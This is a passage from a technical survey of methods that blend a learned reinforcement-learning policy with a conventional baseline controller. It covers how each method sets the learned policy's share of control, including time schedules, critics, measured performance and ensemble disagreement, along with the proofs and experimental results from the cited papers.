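where $c_s$ is the difference between the learned and baseline commands at step $s$. The other term, $d_s$, is an estimate of the departure that would have best countered the plant's unmodelled behaviour. The algorithm computes it from the gap between the states that the linear model predicted and those that followed. If the policy departed from the baseline by 2 and then by 1, when 1 and 0.5 would have been right, $\lambda'$ is 0.5. If its departures mostly went in the wrong direction, $\lambda'$ is negative and the policy loses its share for good. The formula treats the policy as if it were the baseline plus a response to forecasts, which a neural network need not be, but the proofs hold for any way of choosing $\lambda'$.

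#### What the proofs guarantee

The theorems cover plants of the form $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + f_t(x_t,u_t)$, where the designer knows $A$ and $B$ but not $f_t$. The unknown part must be zero at the target and must change slowly with the state and command. Its maximum rate of change, $C_\ell$, has to satisfy

$$\gamma = \rho + C_F C_\ell(1+\|K\|) < 1,$$

where $K$ is the baseline's gain, and $C_F$ and $\rho$ describe how quickly the baseline reduces deviations in the linear model. For the scalar plant, this becomes $0.5 + 1.7C_\ell < 1$, so $C_\ell$ must be below about 0.29. Requiring $f_t$ to be zero at the target also rules out a steady wind.

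Under these conditions, the deviation eventually shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^t$, however bad the learned policy is. But the bound also contains the factor $(\mu/\gamma)^{t_0}$, where $t_0$ is the step at which the share or the deviation reaches zero, and $\mu$ increases with the policy's error. If $\mu/\gamma$ is 2 and $t_0$ is 10, the factor is 1,024. So the theorem allows a bad policy to cause a very large deviation before the baseline takes over, which might break a real machine.

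A second theorem bounds the competitive ratio, which is the controller's total cost divided by the lowest cost possible with full advance knowledge of $f_t$. This bound improves when the final share is larger, but a slower decline of the share weakens the stability bound. The competitive-ratio bound also applies only if the learned policy is already close to optimal. For a bad policy, the method guarantees that the plant settles, but not that the total cost is within any fixed multiple of the optimum.

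#### CartPole and car charging

In the CartPole test, the adaptive policy stabilised the pole at large starting angles where the A2C and PPO agents failed. Both controllers could only push left or right with a fixed force. When they disagreed, giving the learned agent a share of 0.8 produced 60% of the full force in its direction, and a share of 0.5 would have produced no force. Li and colleagues also dropped the fixed step $\alpha$ and used a limit of 0.2 in the online calculation, to keep the baseline from taking over too quickly. The theorems assume the fixed step, so they do not directly cover the version tested.

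The charging results described earlier come from the same algorithm. The combination earned 7% less reward than the learned agent alone in late 2019, 10% more from February to May 2020 (839.7 against 765.7), and 27% more in summer 2021. The simulation broke one of the theory's assumptions, because new cars kept arriving even when the system was at its target. Li and colleagues do not report the LQR's reward on its own, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from mixing and how much the LQR would have achieved alone.

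### Consistency and robustness

In late 2019, the combination gave up some reward for protection that helped later. Researchers who study algorithms with unreliable advice describe this trade-off in terms of consistency, which is how close the cost comes to the optimum when the advice is correct, and robustness, which is how high the cost can get when the advice is arbitrarily bad.

The measures come from problems such as ski rental, in which a skier must decide each day whether to rent or buy without knowing how long the season will last. Li, Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm for this problem that uses a forecast of the season's length. At one setting, the skier pays at most 1.5 times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right and at most 3 times if it is wrong. At a setting that relies more on the forecast, the limits are 1.1 and 11. *Chasing Convex Bodies and Functions with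 Black-Box Advice* (Christianson, Handina and Wierman, 2022) studies a version closer to a learned policy, in which the advice consists of proposed decisions and the objective penalizes changing from one decision to another.

For some systems, robustness matters more than average savings in energy costs or carbon emissions. *Learning-Augmented Online Control* (2025) gives the example of a water tank that also supplies fire protection. Machine learning can reduce the energy costs and emissions of such systems, but one bad decision could leave too little water to fight a fire.

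#### Mixing forecasts instead of commands

Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, brought these measures to control. Their plant is linear, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, with unknown disturbances $w_t$. The controller receives a forecast $\hat w_t$ of every disturbance but no information about the forecast's accuracy. It uses

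$$u_t = -Kx_t - \lambda g_t,$$

where $-Kx_t$ is the usual LQR command and $g_t$ is the adjustment that would be optimal if the forecast were right. A share of 1 gives model predictive control with the forecast, and a share of 0 gives the plain LQR.

This is still a weighted average of two commands, but both contain the same feedback, $-Kx_t$. Only the response to the forecast changes with $\lambda$, so the matrix $F = A - BK$ stays the same and the instability from the earlier example cannot occur. A bad forecast still pushes the plant off course, as a disturbance would.

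On the scalar plant, let the adjustment simply cancel the forecast disturbance, so that $u = -0.7x - \lambda\hat w$. With a steady wind of 0.8, $x$ settles at $2(0.8-\lambda\hat w)$:

| Share | Forecast correct ($\hat w = 0.8$) | Forecast reversed ($\hat w = -0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 |

A larger share improves the middle column and worsens the last one. Li, Yang and colleagues prove a bound with the same shape for the general linear case. The competitive ratio is at most

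$$1 + 2\|H\|\left(\frac{\lambda^2\varepsilon}{\mathrm{OPT}} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{C}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the total forecast error, weighted by its effect on the commands, $\mathrm{OPT}$ is the lowest possible cost, and $\|H\|$ and $C$ depend on the plant and the cost weights. The first term in the brackets is the price of following a wrong forecast. The second is the price of ignoring a good one. The share that minimises their sum is

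$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{OPT}}{\mathrm{OPT}+C\varepsilon},$$

which is 1 for a perfect forecast and approaches 0 as the error grows. With this share, the bound never exceeds its value for the plain LQR.

Consistency and robustness can also be misleading measures. Li, Yang and colleagues construct a controller that follows the forecast until the accumulated error passes a tiny threshold, then ignores the forecast permanently. In the long run, this controller has the best possible consistency and robustness, yet it is nearly useless because real forecasts are never perfect and a small error is enough to make it stop using them. The researchers therefore look for bounds that hold at every level of error.

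#### Averaging controllers in another form

Forecasts keep the average stable because they do not depend on the plant's state. A learned policy reacts to the state, so the same argument does not directly apply. *Combining model-based controller and ML advice via convex reparameterization* (Shen, Wierman and Qu, 2024) describes both the learned and the conventional controller by their responses to past disturbances instead of to the current state. In this form, the average of two stable controllers is also stable. Shen and colleagues prove that their adaptive combination has the stability of the conventional controller and performance bounds similar to those of the learned one. The method requires translating the learned policy into this form, not just averaging the two controllers' outputs.

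### Shares that can recover

The best share depends on the forecast error, which nobody knows in advance. Li, Yang and colleagues therefore also give a self-tuning version. At each step, it computes the share that would have worked best on the disturbances and forecasts so far. Unlike the share in the adaptive $\lambda$-confident policy, this share can rise again after falling.

Its bound no longer grows without limit as the forecast gets worse, but it has an extra term that depends on how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over time. This term is small when they vary smoothly, as when a robot follows a smooth path, because the past is then a good guide to the best share, but abrupt changes make it large.

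Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, removes this term for linear plants and extends the approach to nonlinear ones with constraints. The controller averages the forecast with a safe default value, such as zero disturbance, and gives the result to a model predictive controller, which computes the command. Since each forecast covers the next $k$ steps, its error is known only $k$ steps later. The algorithm then adjusts the share in the direction that would have reduced that error:

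$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{t-k} - \beta\,\nabla\xi_{t-k}(\lambda_{t-k}),$$

keeping the result between 0 and 1. Here $\xi$ is the squared error of the averaged forecast and $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment.

The bound for nonlinear plants depends mainly on a combination of two errors, that of the forecast and that of the default:

$$\frac{\|\varepsilon\|^2\,\|\bar\varepsilon\|^2}{\|\varepsilon\|^2+\|\bar\varepsilon\|^2}.$$

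This value is always below the smaller of the two squared errors. If they are 1 and 100, the value is 0.99, so one good source is enough to keep it low. The loss from learning the share grows more slowly than the length of the run, so its average per step goes to zero.

Li also proves that the controller always respects the plant's constraints, but the proof makes the strong assumption that any command that keeps the plant within its limits for one possible value of the unknown parameters does so for all of them. Safety therefore comes from this assumption, and the learned policy's share of the command affects only the cost.

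In one simulation, a robot followed a curved path for 200 steps. During the middle third, Li added large errors to the forecasts in two of every five steps. The controller that fully followed the forecasts became unstable. The adaptive controller's share fell to nearly zero during the attack, and it had the lowest total cost of the four controllers, including the plain LQR and the earlier self-tuning version. The errors began suddenly, but they were easy to detect because the simulation revealed every true disturbance after a short delay.

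A real robot may not get this information. Li's open problems include handling noisy or partial feedback and using a learned policy's commands as advice. The method's guarantees therefore cover learned forecasts but not learned policies.

### Limits on any method

Some loss is unavoidable when advice may be wrong, and an algorithm that follows good advice more closely loses more when the advice is bad. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026) proves this for a related problem, in which a buyer must acquire a fixed amount of energy at changing prices and pays an extra charge for the largest single purchase. The proof compares two situations that start with the same prices and the same advice to buy early. In one, the advice is right, so a consistent algorithm must buy a substantial amount. In the other, the advice is wrong, but the algorithm cannot yet distinguish the two situations, so it buys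 just as much.

The same reasoning applies to a machine when an early mistake is irreversible. A self-tuning share can recover from a bad forecast when it faces a long run of small errors, because each error does little harm and provides information about the next, but it cannot undo a collision caused by the first bad proposal.

For linear plants, Li also gives a lower bound on the competitive ratio that matches the upper bound up to constant factors. Li states the theorem for every possible controller, but the proof uses the cost formula for controllers with a fixed share, so the bound most directly limits those controllers. The theorem also requires as many independent actuators as state variables, which the simulated robot lacks. For nonlinear plants, no matching lower bound is known.

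### Learning the weights on a small car

The original Simplex architecture switches abruptly between its two controllers, which can be harmful. In a pacemaker, for example, a jump from 65 to 120 beats per minute can make the patient dizzy. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) replaces the switch with a weighted average of the two controllers' commands and uses reinforcement learning to choose the weights. Ramakrishna and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car.

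One controller was a neural network trained on 6,000 labelled camera images to predict steering. The other detected the lane markings with conventional image processing and steered straight ahead, 30 degrees left, or 30 degrees right. If the network proposed 10 degrees to the right and the lane detector proposed 30, giving the network a share of 0.8 resulted in a command of 14 degrees to the right.

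A separate learning algorithm adjusted the network's share of the command in steps of 0.05 and changed the car's speed. Its reward was the speed multiplied by a factor that fell when only one lane marking was visible to the camera, with a large penalty when none was. After training, the network's share was about 0.95 on straight sections, 0.85 near curves and 0.80 in them.

At 0.65 metres per second, the car with learned shares left the track 3 times in ten laps. In the curves alone, it left 8 times with only the network and 10 times with only the lane detector. Overall, Ramakrishna and colleagues report 60% fewer departures than with the network alone. The counts are small and come from the track on which the algorithm learned the shares, so they are weak evidence of how well the shares would work elsewhere.

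The lane detector was also a poor safe controller, leaving the track more often than the network did above 0.35 metres per second. The improvement therefore cannot have come from handing control to a reliable baseline. More likely, the two controllers made different mistakes, which partly cancelled in the average. The mistakes are not guaranteed to cancel at any given moment, and Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend the method only where occasional violations are tolerable. Early on, the car sometimes left the track in situations where the algorithm had not yet learned how much control to give each controller.

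Running both controllers and choosing each one's share of the command took about 130 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 80 for either controller alone. Ramakrishna and colleagues estimated that the car had to react within 9 centimetres of travel to stay on the track in a curve. By their formula, the longer delay lowered its maximum safe speed from about 1.1 to 0.7 metres per second.

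## Raising the share as the learned policy improves

A share low enough to be safe with an untrained network limits what the network can contribute once trained, so many methods start near zero and raise the share during training. Some raise it with the number of training steps, others when a critic estimates that the learned command is good, and others when measured performance in the states concerned is good enough. A schedule based on training steps raises the share even if the policy has not improved. A critic can be wrong about commands missing from its training data, and good average performance can hide failures in rare states. A rising share also passes through intermediate values, where mixing the commands of two controllers can be unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Some methods therefore alternate between the controllers instead of mixing their commands.

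### Handover by the clock

The simplest schedule is linear. *UniBYD* (2025), a system for training robot hands, mixes the policy's command with one from a recorded demonstration. The demonstration's weight in training epoch $e$ is $\max(0, 1 - e/T)$, so it reaches zero after $T$ epochs. Early in training, the demonstrated commands keep the policy's errors from accumulating, so the policy can learn each step almost in isolation.

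Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Controller Fusion*, used a timed schedule for a mobile robot that must cross an arena with obstacles and earns a reward only on arrival. Each controller proposes a Gaussian distribution over commands, and the method multiplies the two:

$$\pi(u|s) \propto \pi_L(u|s)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_b(u|s)^{\alpha}.$$

The gate $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 along an S-shaped curve as training proceeds. The product is again Gaussian, and the learned policy's share of its mean is

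$$\lambda = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_b^2}{(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_b^2 + \alpha\,\sigma_L^2},$$

where $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_L$ are the standard deviations of the two proposals. Halfway through, at $\alpha = 0.5$, equal spreads give a share of 0.5. If the learned policy's spread is twice the baseline's, its share is only 0.2. This is not yet a test of the policy's competence, because the spread during training reflects how much the algorithm explores.

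Over ten training runs, this method learned faster than the alternatives and found shorter paths than the baseline. A version without the gate quickly settled at about the baseline's level, because the mixed command always stayed between those of the two controllers and the policy's own commands could not be fully tested.

At the end of the schedule, the policy was still not ready for full authority in new environments. In a simulated arena where it had not trained, the policy alone scored 0.608 on a measure combining success with path length, against 0.666 for the baseline. On a real robot in a cluttered office, it failed to complete either test route without a collision. Rana and colleagues therefore kept the baseline after training and weighted the two controllers by the disagreement among five trained policies. This combination scored 0.728 in the new arena. It completed both office routes,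 in 184 and 131 seconds, compared with 271 and 148 for the baseline.

They had already suggested that the gate should ideally follow the policy's performance. A year later, in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021) called tuning such gates tedious and pointed out that after the handover, the policy keeps exploring without the baseline to keep it safe.

### Why a critic misjudges untried commands

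A critic seems a natural replacement for the clock, since many algorithms train one anyway. Its training target for a step with reward $r$ is

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q(s', u_L(s')),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $u_L(s')$ is the command that the learned policy would choose there. If the baseline controls the plant, the data contain the baseline's command in $s'$ but often not the learned one. As Rana and colleagues explain, the network then has to extrapolate from other commands, and its estimate can be unpredictable.

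Suppose the baseline always brakes in front of an obstacle and the learned policy would accelerate. The critic has no data on accelerating there and values it at 14, although the true value is −50. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this estimate contributes 12.6 to the target for the previous step instead of −45, so the error spreads to earlier states. Training also steers the policy towards commands the critic overrates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this effect in algorithms that always pick the highest-valued action and therefore tend to choose actions whose values are most overestimated. Accelerating even once would provide data to correct the estimate, but the baseline never does so.

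*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) isolates this problem with pairs of identical networks playing Atari games. One network in each pair chose the actions, and the other learned from the same data without acting. The passive network generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million training steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average across 57 games. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active network usually took, but less similar for other actions.

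A critic trained mostly on baseline data has the same weakness. Its estimates can be accurate for the baseline's commands but poor for the learned policy's, which it has to evaluate before the learned policy is given more authority. CHEQ, a method covered in the next section, addresses this by lowering the share when several critics disagree.

### The agency-transferring method

To choose which controller's command to execute at each step, Bolychev and colleagues combine a critic with a clock. The learned policy acts if at least one of two conditions holds:

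$$Q(s,u_L) \ge Q^\dagger + \nu \qquad\text{or}\qquad U \le p\,d^{\,k}.$$

In the first condition, the benchmark $Q^\dagger$ is the highest value the critic has given a learned command so far in the episode, counting only improvements of at least the margin $\nu$. In the second, $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $k$ is the number of steps since the episode began, and $p$ and $d$ set the initial permission probability and its decay.

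With $p = 0.5$ and $d = 0.9$, the random draw lets the learned policy act with probability $0.5 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.17$ at step 10 and 0.02 at step 30. Over a long episode, it allows about $p/(1-d) = 5$ learned actions in total. Early in training, the baseline therefore usually finishes the episode, unless the critic condition intervenes often.

The critic condition compares the critic's value for the current learned command with its values for learned commands earlier in the episode, not with its value for the baseline's command. Suppose the benchmark is −40 and the baseline then moves the plant closer to its goal, where the critic assigns −35 to the learned command and −30 to the baseline's. The learned policy then acts, even though the baseline's command has the higher value. Meeting the condition is a sign that the episode is going well, which is a weaker reason for a handover than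 evidence that the learned command is better.

Between episodes, the algorithm raises $p$ linearly towards 1. It then chooses $d$ so that the expected number of randomly permitted actions also rises steadily, until it equals the episode length. In the experiments, both $p$ and $d$ reached 1 after 2.7 million of 3 million training steps, and the baseline did not act after that. The critic influences which policy acts within an episode, but the schedule for removing the baseline depends only on the number of training steps.

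Bolychev and colleagues recommend that random draws initially permit about 20% of actions, so that the data do not come almost entirely from the baseline. Their own settings for one task, $p = 0.8$ and $d = 0.995$ over 1,500 steps, permit about 11%.

#### Goal-reaching in two simulated tasks

In the first task, an underwater vehicle must reach a target at the surface without entering a contaminated zone. The baseline reaches the target but often drives through the zone. In the second, a robot moving at constant speed should collect a moving treasure before it goes to its goal, while the baseline heads straight for the goal. Bolychev and colleagues trained each method ten times with each of two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC. The table gives the percentage of episodes that reached the goal in the last 300,000 steps, after the baseline's removal from their method:

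| Method | Underwater, TD3 | Underwater, SAC | Treasure, TD3 | Treasure, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency transfer | 99.2 | 99.5 | 94.1 | 85.1 |
| Residual learning | 95.6 | 99.1 | 76.2 | 66.6 |
| Learning without a baseline | 76.4 | 90.3 | 31.7 | 11.0 |
| Baseline alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The advantage over residual learning is large in the treasure task, but in the underwater task with SAC it is smaller than the variation between runs. The standalone policies collected the treasure in more than 99% of episodes, compared with 17% for the baseline, and their deepest intrusion into the contaminated zone averaged 0.01 or less, compared with 0.54. However, the baseline always reached the goal, while after the handover 6% to 15% of episodes in the treasure task ended without reaching it.

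The rate dipped slightly near the end of the handover, when the baseline acted too rarely to correct the learned policy's mistakes. Removing the baseline earlier or giving the learned policy too much authority at the start made goal-reaching worse. Disabling the critic condition lowered the reward or left it about the same, so the condition seems to help learning despite its indirect comparison.

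#### What the proofs assume

While the baseline is present, the proof relies on the learned policy acting only a finite number of times per episode. Each critic-triggered action raises the benchmark by at least $\nu$, and the critic's values have an upper limit, so these actions must eventually stop. The random permissions also run out because their probability decays. After the last learned action, the baseline alone controls the plant and reaches the goal as reliably as it would if it had started from that state.

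This argument holds only if the baseline can recover from any state and the episode has unlimited length. With the margin of 0.01 used in the experiments, a critic whose values span 100 could trigger about 10,000 learned actions, far more than a 1,500-step episode allows. Bolychev and colleagues present the theorem as an explanation of their results and state that it is not a guarantee.

A separate theorem covers the standalone policy. It assumes that the combination of both controllers, with its weights and schedule frozen, settles within a distance $R$ of the goal with probability at least $1-\varphi$. It also assumes that the paths of the combination and the standalone policy, started from the same state, differ by at most $\Delta$ on average, measured at the point where they are furthest apart. Then for any extra distance $h$, the standalone policy settles within $R+h$ with probability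 at least

$$1 - \varphi - \frac{\Delta}{h}.$$

For example, if the combination settles within 0.4 of the goal 99% of the time and the average largest gap is 0.05, the standalone policy settles within 0.9 at least 89% of the time. The bound guarantees nothing useful when the gap is large, and nothing in the training method keeps the gap small. Estimating the gap also requires running the standalone policy, and those runs would directly show how often it reaches the goal. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining when a handover should go well than for approving one.

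Neither theorem covers constraints, so a vehicle that crosses the contaminated zone and then settles at the target counts as a success under both. Removing a safety filter after training raises a related problem, because the policy may have come to depend on it.

### A separate share for each state

A learned policy can be good enough to be given more control in some states long before others. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, train a network called the focus module to choose the policy's share of control in each state. Their method, RL-AR, uses a model predictive controller as its baseline. The controller rejects plans that its estimated model of the plant predicts would break the safety limits, so its safety depends on the accuracy of that model.

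The focus module starts with a share of at most 0.001 everywhere. Training then shifts it towards the share that the critic rates highest:

$$\lambda(s) = \arg\max_{\lambda\in[0,1]} Q\big(s,\,(1-\lambda)u_b + \lambda u_L\big).$$

Unlike the rule in the agency-transferring method, this rule evaluates possible commands in the same state. If the learned policy becomes optimal and the baseline is not, the best share is 1, so the learned policy can eventually take full control. Tian and colleagues also prove that when the share is small, even a bad learned policy can change the expected reward only slightly. With a finite table of states and an exact critic, no update of the share lowers the expected reward.

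A real critic makes errors, and the low initial share limits what it can learn. With a share of 0.001, even a learned command that swings across the whole permitted range moves the executed command by only a thousandth of that range, so the critic gets little data on what a different command would do in the same state. The module learns 60 times more slowly than the policy, which reduces the risk from these errors by giving the critic time to learn from slightly larger changes in the executed command before the share rises further. Training two critics and using the lower of their estimates also reduces the risk.

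Tian and colleagues say that the module relies more on the baseline in rarely visited states, but no term in the module's objective requires this. Frequently visited states just contribute more updates, and because one network covers all states, those updates can also change the learned policy's share in rarely visited ones.

#### Failures during training

The tests simulated four plants: blood glucose with insulin as the only control, glucose with insulin and glucagon, a chemical reactor, and CartPole. The baseline's model had the wrong parameters in each. Some of the simulated patient's parameters, for instance, were about two-thirds lower than the model assumed. The table gives the average number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, over five runs:

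| Method | Insulin only | Insulin and glucagon | Reactor | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual learning | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| SAC without a baseline | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

After training, RL-AR earned more reward than the baseline in all four tasks and more than SAC in every task except CartPole, where SAC earned slightly more. In the insulin task, using a single share for all states made progress less steady.

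The baseline alone never failed either, so the table shows that RL-AR preserved the baseline's safety while it learned, but not that it can make up for an unsafe baseline. Tian and colleagues tested this by changing the simulated patient further. With the largest mismatches, all of the first 100 episodes failed, and they attribute every failure to the baseline's misleading model. In one such case, the focus module quickly raised the learned policy's share because the baseline was bad. Control eventually recovered, but the policy had to learn through failures that a real patient might not survive.

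### Waiting for measured performance

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses measured performance, rather than a critic's prediction, to decide when to give the learned policy more control. An existing policy controls the first part of each episode and the learned policy controls the rest. In a 100-step episode, the existing policy might take the first 80 steps and the learned policy the last 20. When the two policies' combined score in separate evaluation runs reaches a threshold, the existing policy's part shrinks to 60 steps, and so on to zero. The learned policy therefore starts with states near the goal and gradually takes over earlier parts of the episode.

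This order can greatly reduce training. Simple random exploration may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Uchendu and colleagues prove that the number grows only polynomially when the existing policy is a suitable guide. The existing policy must visit the states that an optimal policy would visit, but it does not have to choose good commands. For example, a cautious driver who never takes the fast line through a bend would not meet this condition.

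The score applies only to the states the learned policy controlled during evaluation, so passing the 20-step stage reveals little about the 20 steps added next. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that advances based on a moving average of performance, and warns that learning can be disrupted badly enough to lose the current policy. Choosing the switching time at random avoids fixed stages, but the paper finds the resulting policy performs well below the optimum.

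The threshold also has to match its purpose. In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026), a large pretrained model guides the training of a smaller policy until the reward exceeds 3. Rewards stay near 2 while the policy is stuck, and learning proceeds reliably above 3. Passing 3 is therefore a good reason to end the guidance, but it doesn't show whether the policy is safe to run unsupervised.

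### Evidence for each increase

Before a learned policy has any authority, the system can record its proposals while the baseline controls the plant. The record can show commands outside the permitted range and states where the two controllers disagree strongly, but not where the learned commands would have taken the plant. If an operator receives the proposals as advice and carries some of them out, their effects can be observed, but only for proposals the operator found acceptable.

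*Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) describes a two-stage training method of this kind. In the first stage, the agent only learns from an existing controller, which improves from one production batch to the next. In the second, the plant receives a weighted mixture of the controller's and the agent's commands. The controller's weight starts high and falls over the training episodes. The algorithm adjusts this weight automatically to limit the effect of irrational commands from the agent.

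A policy that succeeds at one share may be unsafe at the next higher one. In the previous section's scalar example, the badly trained policy makes the plant unstable at shares above 0.5 but might cause no failures at 0.4. The plant's rate of recovery, however, falls from 50% per step without the policy to 30% at a share of 0.2 and 10% at 0.4. Recording how quickly the plant returns to its target would therefore give earlier warning than counting failures, at least in a plant this simple.

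Ruling out rare failures also takes many trials. If a controller completes $n$ independent trials without failing, its true failure rate is below roughly $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Thirty trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%, and showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. The bound assumes a fixed policy at a fixed share, so further training or another increase in the share weakens the evidence. Each region of states also needs its own trials, since success on straight roads is not evidence about icy bends.

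Engineers may be unwilling to run enough trials in the most dangerous regions. For aircraft, *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) proposes setting the learned policy's authority by flight condition, giving it more where engineers have good models and less near a stall or at the limits of the control surfaces. Such a schedule relies on engineers' knowledge of the aircraft and can keep authority low near a stall even if the policy flies well elsewhere.

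## Reducing authority when signals disagree

Engineers cannot list in advance every condition in which a learned policy performs poorly, so several methods reduce the policy's authority when warning signs appear while the machine is running. The usual sign is a disagreement between two quantities that should be close, such as two networks' estimates of the same value.

### What each disagreement reveals

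Ensemble disagreement is the spread in the outputs of several separately trained networks. Networks that start from different random weights tend to produce similar outputs where they have plenty of training data and different outputs where they have little. A large spread therefore suggests an unfamiliar state or command, but it does not reveal an error that all the networks share.

Computing the distance between the learned and baseline commands requires no extra networks. This distance measures how much the choice of controller changes the command, but it doesn't indicate which controller is right.

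The temporal-difference error compares a critic's prediction with what happens one step later:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t).$$

Suppose the critic assigned a value of 50 to a command, the reward was 2, and the critic assigns 40 to the next command. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is $2 + 36 - 50 = -12$, so the outcome was worse than predicted. This signal uses evidence from the plant, but it is available only after a command has taken effect, and only for the command the plant received. A gust of wind can cause a large error even when the critic is perfect. The error also depends on the critic's next estimate, so consistent mistakes nearly cancel. If both values are 50 too high and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error changes by only 0.5.

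### Disagreement among critics

Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, set the learned policy's share from ensemble disagreement. Their method, CHEQ, trains five critics and computes the standard deviation $u$ of their estimates for the proposed command. The share at the next step is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \begin{cases}1 & u < 0.03\\ 0.2 + 0.8\,\dfrac{0.15-u}{0.12} & 0.03 \le u \le 0.15\\ 0.2 & u > 0.15.\end{cases}$$

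A spread of 0.09, for example, gives a share of 0.6. The share never falls below 0.2, even when the critics disagree strongly.

Critics disagree most early in training, when data are scarce, as *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) also found. In principle, a rule based on their disagreement can therefore give an untrained policy little authority without a time-based schedule. Cramer and colleagues nevertheless keep the policy's share low for the first 5,000 steps, however much the critics disagree. After that, in the version with one network update per simulation step, the shares were at first distributed almost evenly over the permitted range, then moved slowly towards 1.

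Cramer and colleagues chose the two thresholds from the range of spreads in one training run. The spread is in units of reward, so multiplying every reward by ten would also multiply the spread by about ten and require new thresholds. *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies* (2026) normalises the estimates first, which should reduce this dependence. It multiplies the learned critic's contribution to a planner by $e^{-\kappa\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread and $\kappa$ a tuning constant. This spread includes disagreement about the critics' gradients, because critics can agree on a command's value and still disagree about which change would improve it.

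#### Why the policy has to observe its share

A changing share makes the policy's task harder to learn. Suppose the baseline holds a steering wheel straight and the policy proposes 10 degrees. The wheel turns by 2 degrees at a share of 0.2 and by 10 degrees at a share of 1. Unless the state includes the share, the same proposal in the same state has different effects at different times. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a stationary problem, in which the state and the policy's action fix the probabilities of what happens next. CHEQ therefore gives the share $\lambda$ as an extra input to the policy and to the critics, which estimate $Q(s,a,\lambda)$.

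Cramer and colleagues illustrate this on a cart and pole with a deliberately bad baseline, which always pushes the cart to the left with the same force $F$. When the pole is upright and still, the executed force should be zero. The policy must then push to the right with a force of

$$a = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}F,$$

which is $F$ at a share of 0.5 and only $F/4$ at a share of 0.8.

When the two controllers had equal, fixed weights, a policy that learned from records of the executed commands failed to balance the pole. It had learned to propose zero force, so the mixture pushed the cart to the left. A policy that learned from records of its own proposals balanced the pole, and so did one that also observed its share of the weight. When that share rose steadily from 0 to 1, only the policy that observed it succeeded.

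As a simplification, CHEQ uses the current share for the next state too when it computes a critic's training target. The critics therefore estimate future reward as if the share stayed constant, although the rule can change it at every step.

#### Results on the race track

The main test used a simulated car that earned reward for speed along a track and paid a penalty for leaving it. The baseline followed the centre line at no more than 8 metres per second. Cramer and colleagues trained ten policies with each method on one track. With one network update per simulation step, CHEQ reached about the same final reward as a policy trained without a baseline, with fewer failures during training. A fixed share of 0.5 caused even fewer failures but earned much less reward. With 20 updates per step, CHEQ learned faster and left the track fewer than 20 times per training run on average.

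The trained policies then drove on ten new tracks without further training. The CHEQ version with one update per step completed 97% of the runs and the version with 20 completed 95%, while the baseline completed all of them. Both CHEQ versions drove notably faster than the baseline, and the other learned methods failed frequently.

Cramer and colleagues report that in all eight failed runs, the critics' disagreement rose and control shifted to the baseline as intended, but the baseline could not keep the car on the track. (Their appendix counts two failures, not five, for the version with 20 updates.) A baseline designed for slow driving can take over at a speed it would never reach on its own. Cramer and colleagues had already softened the baseline's braking at high speed to make such handovers less abrupt. A correct warning is therefore not enough if the baseline can no longer recover,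 which is why some fallback systems check whether the state itself is safe.

### Disagreement among policies

Bayesian controller fusion, which Rana and colleagues developed to replace a timed gate, measures the spread of proposed commands instead of their estimated values. It trains ten policies, each of which outputs a mean command $\mu_m$ and an exploration variance $\sigma_m^2$. The combined variance is

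$$\sigma_L^2 = \frac{1}{10}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\mu_m),$$

so it rises when the policies explore widely and when their mean commands differ. Without the timed gate, the earlier formula for the learned share becomes $\lambda = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_L^2)$, with $\sigma_b^2$ as the variance of the baseline's command.

In one simulated navigation test, Rana and colleagues moved the trained policies to an unfamiliar arena after 390,000 steps. The policies' spread rose and control shifted towards the baseline, then back towards the policies as they learned the new arena. Over all of training, the method improved on the baseline's performance by 116% in navigation and 282% in a robot-arm task, compared with 95% and 110% for residual learning.

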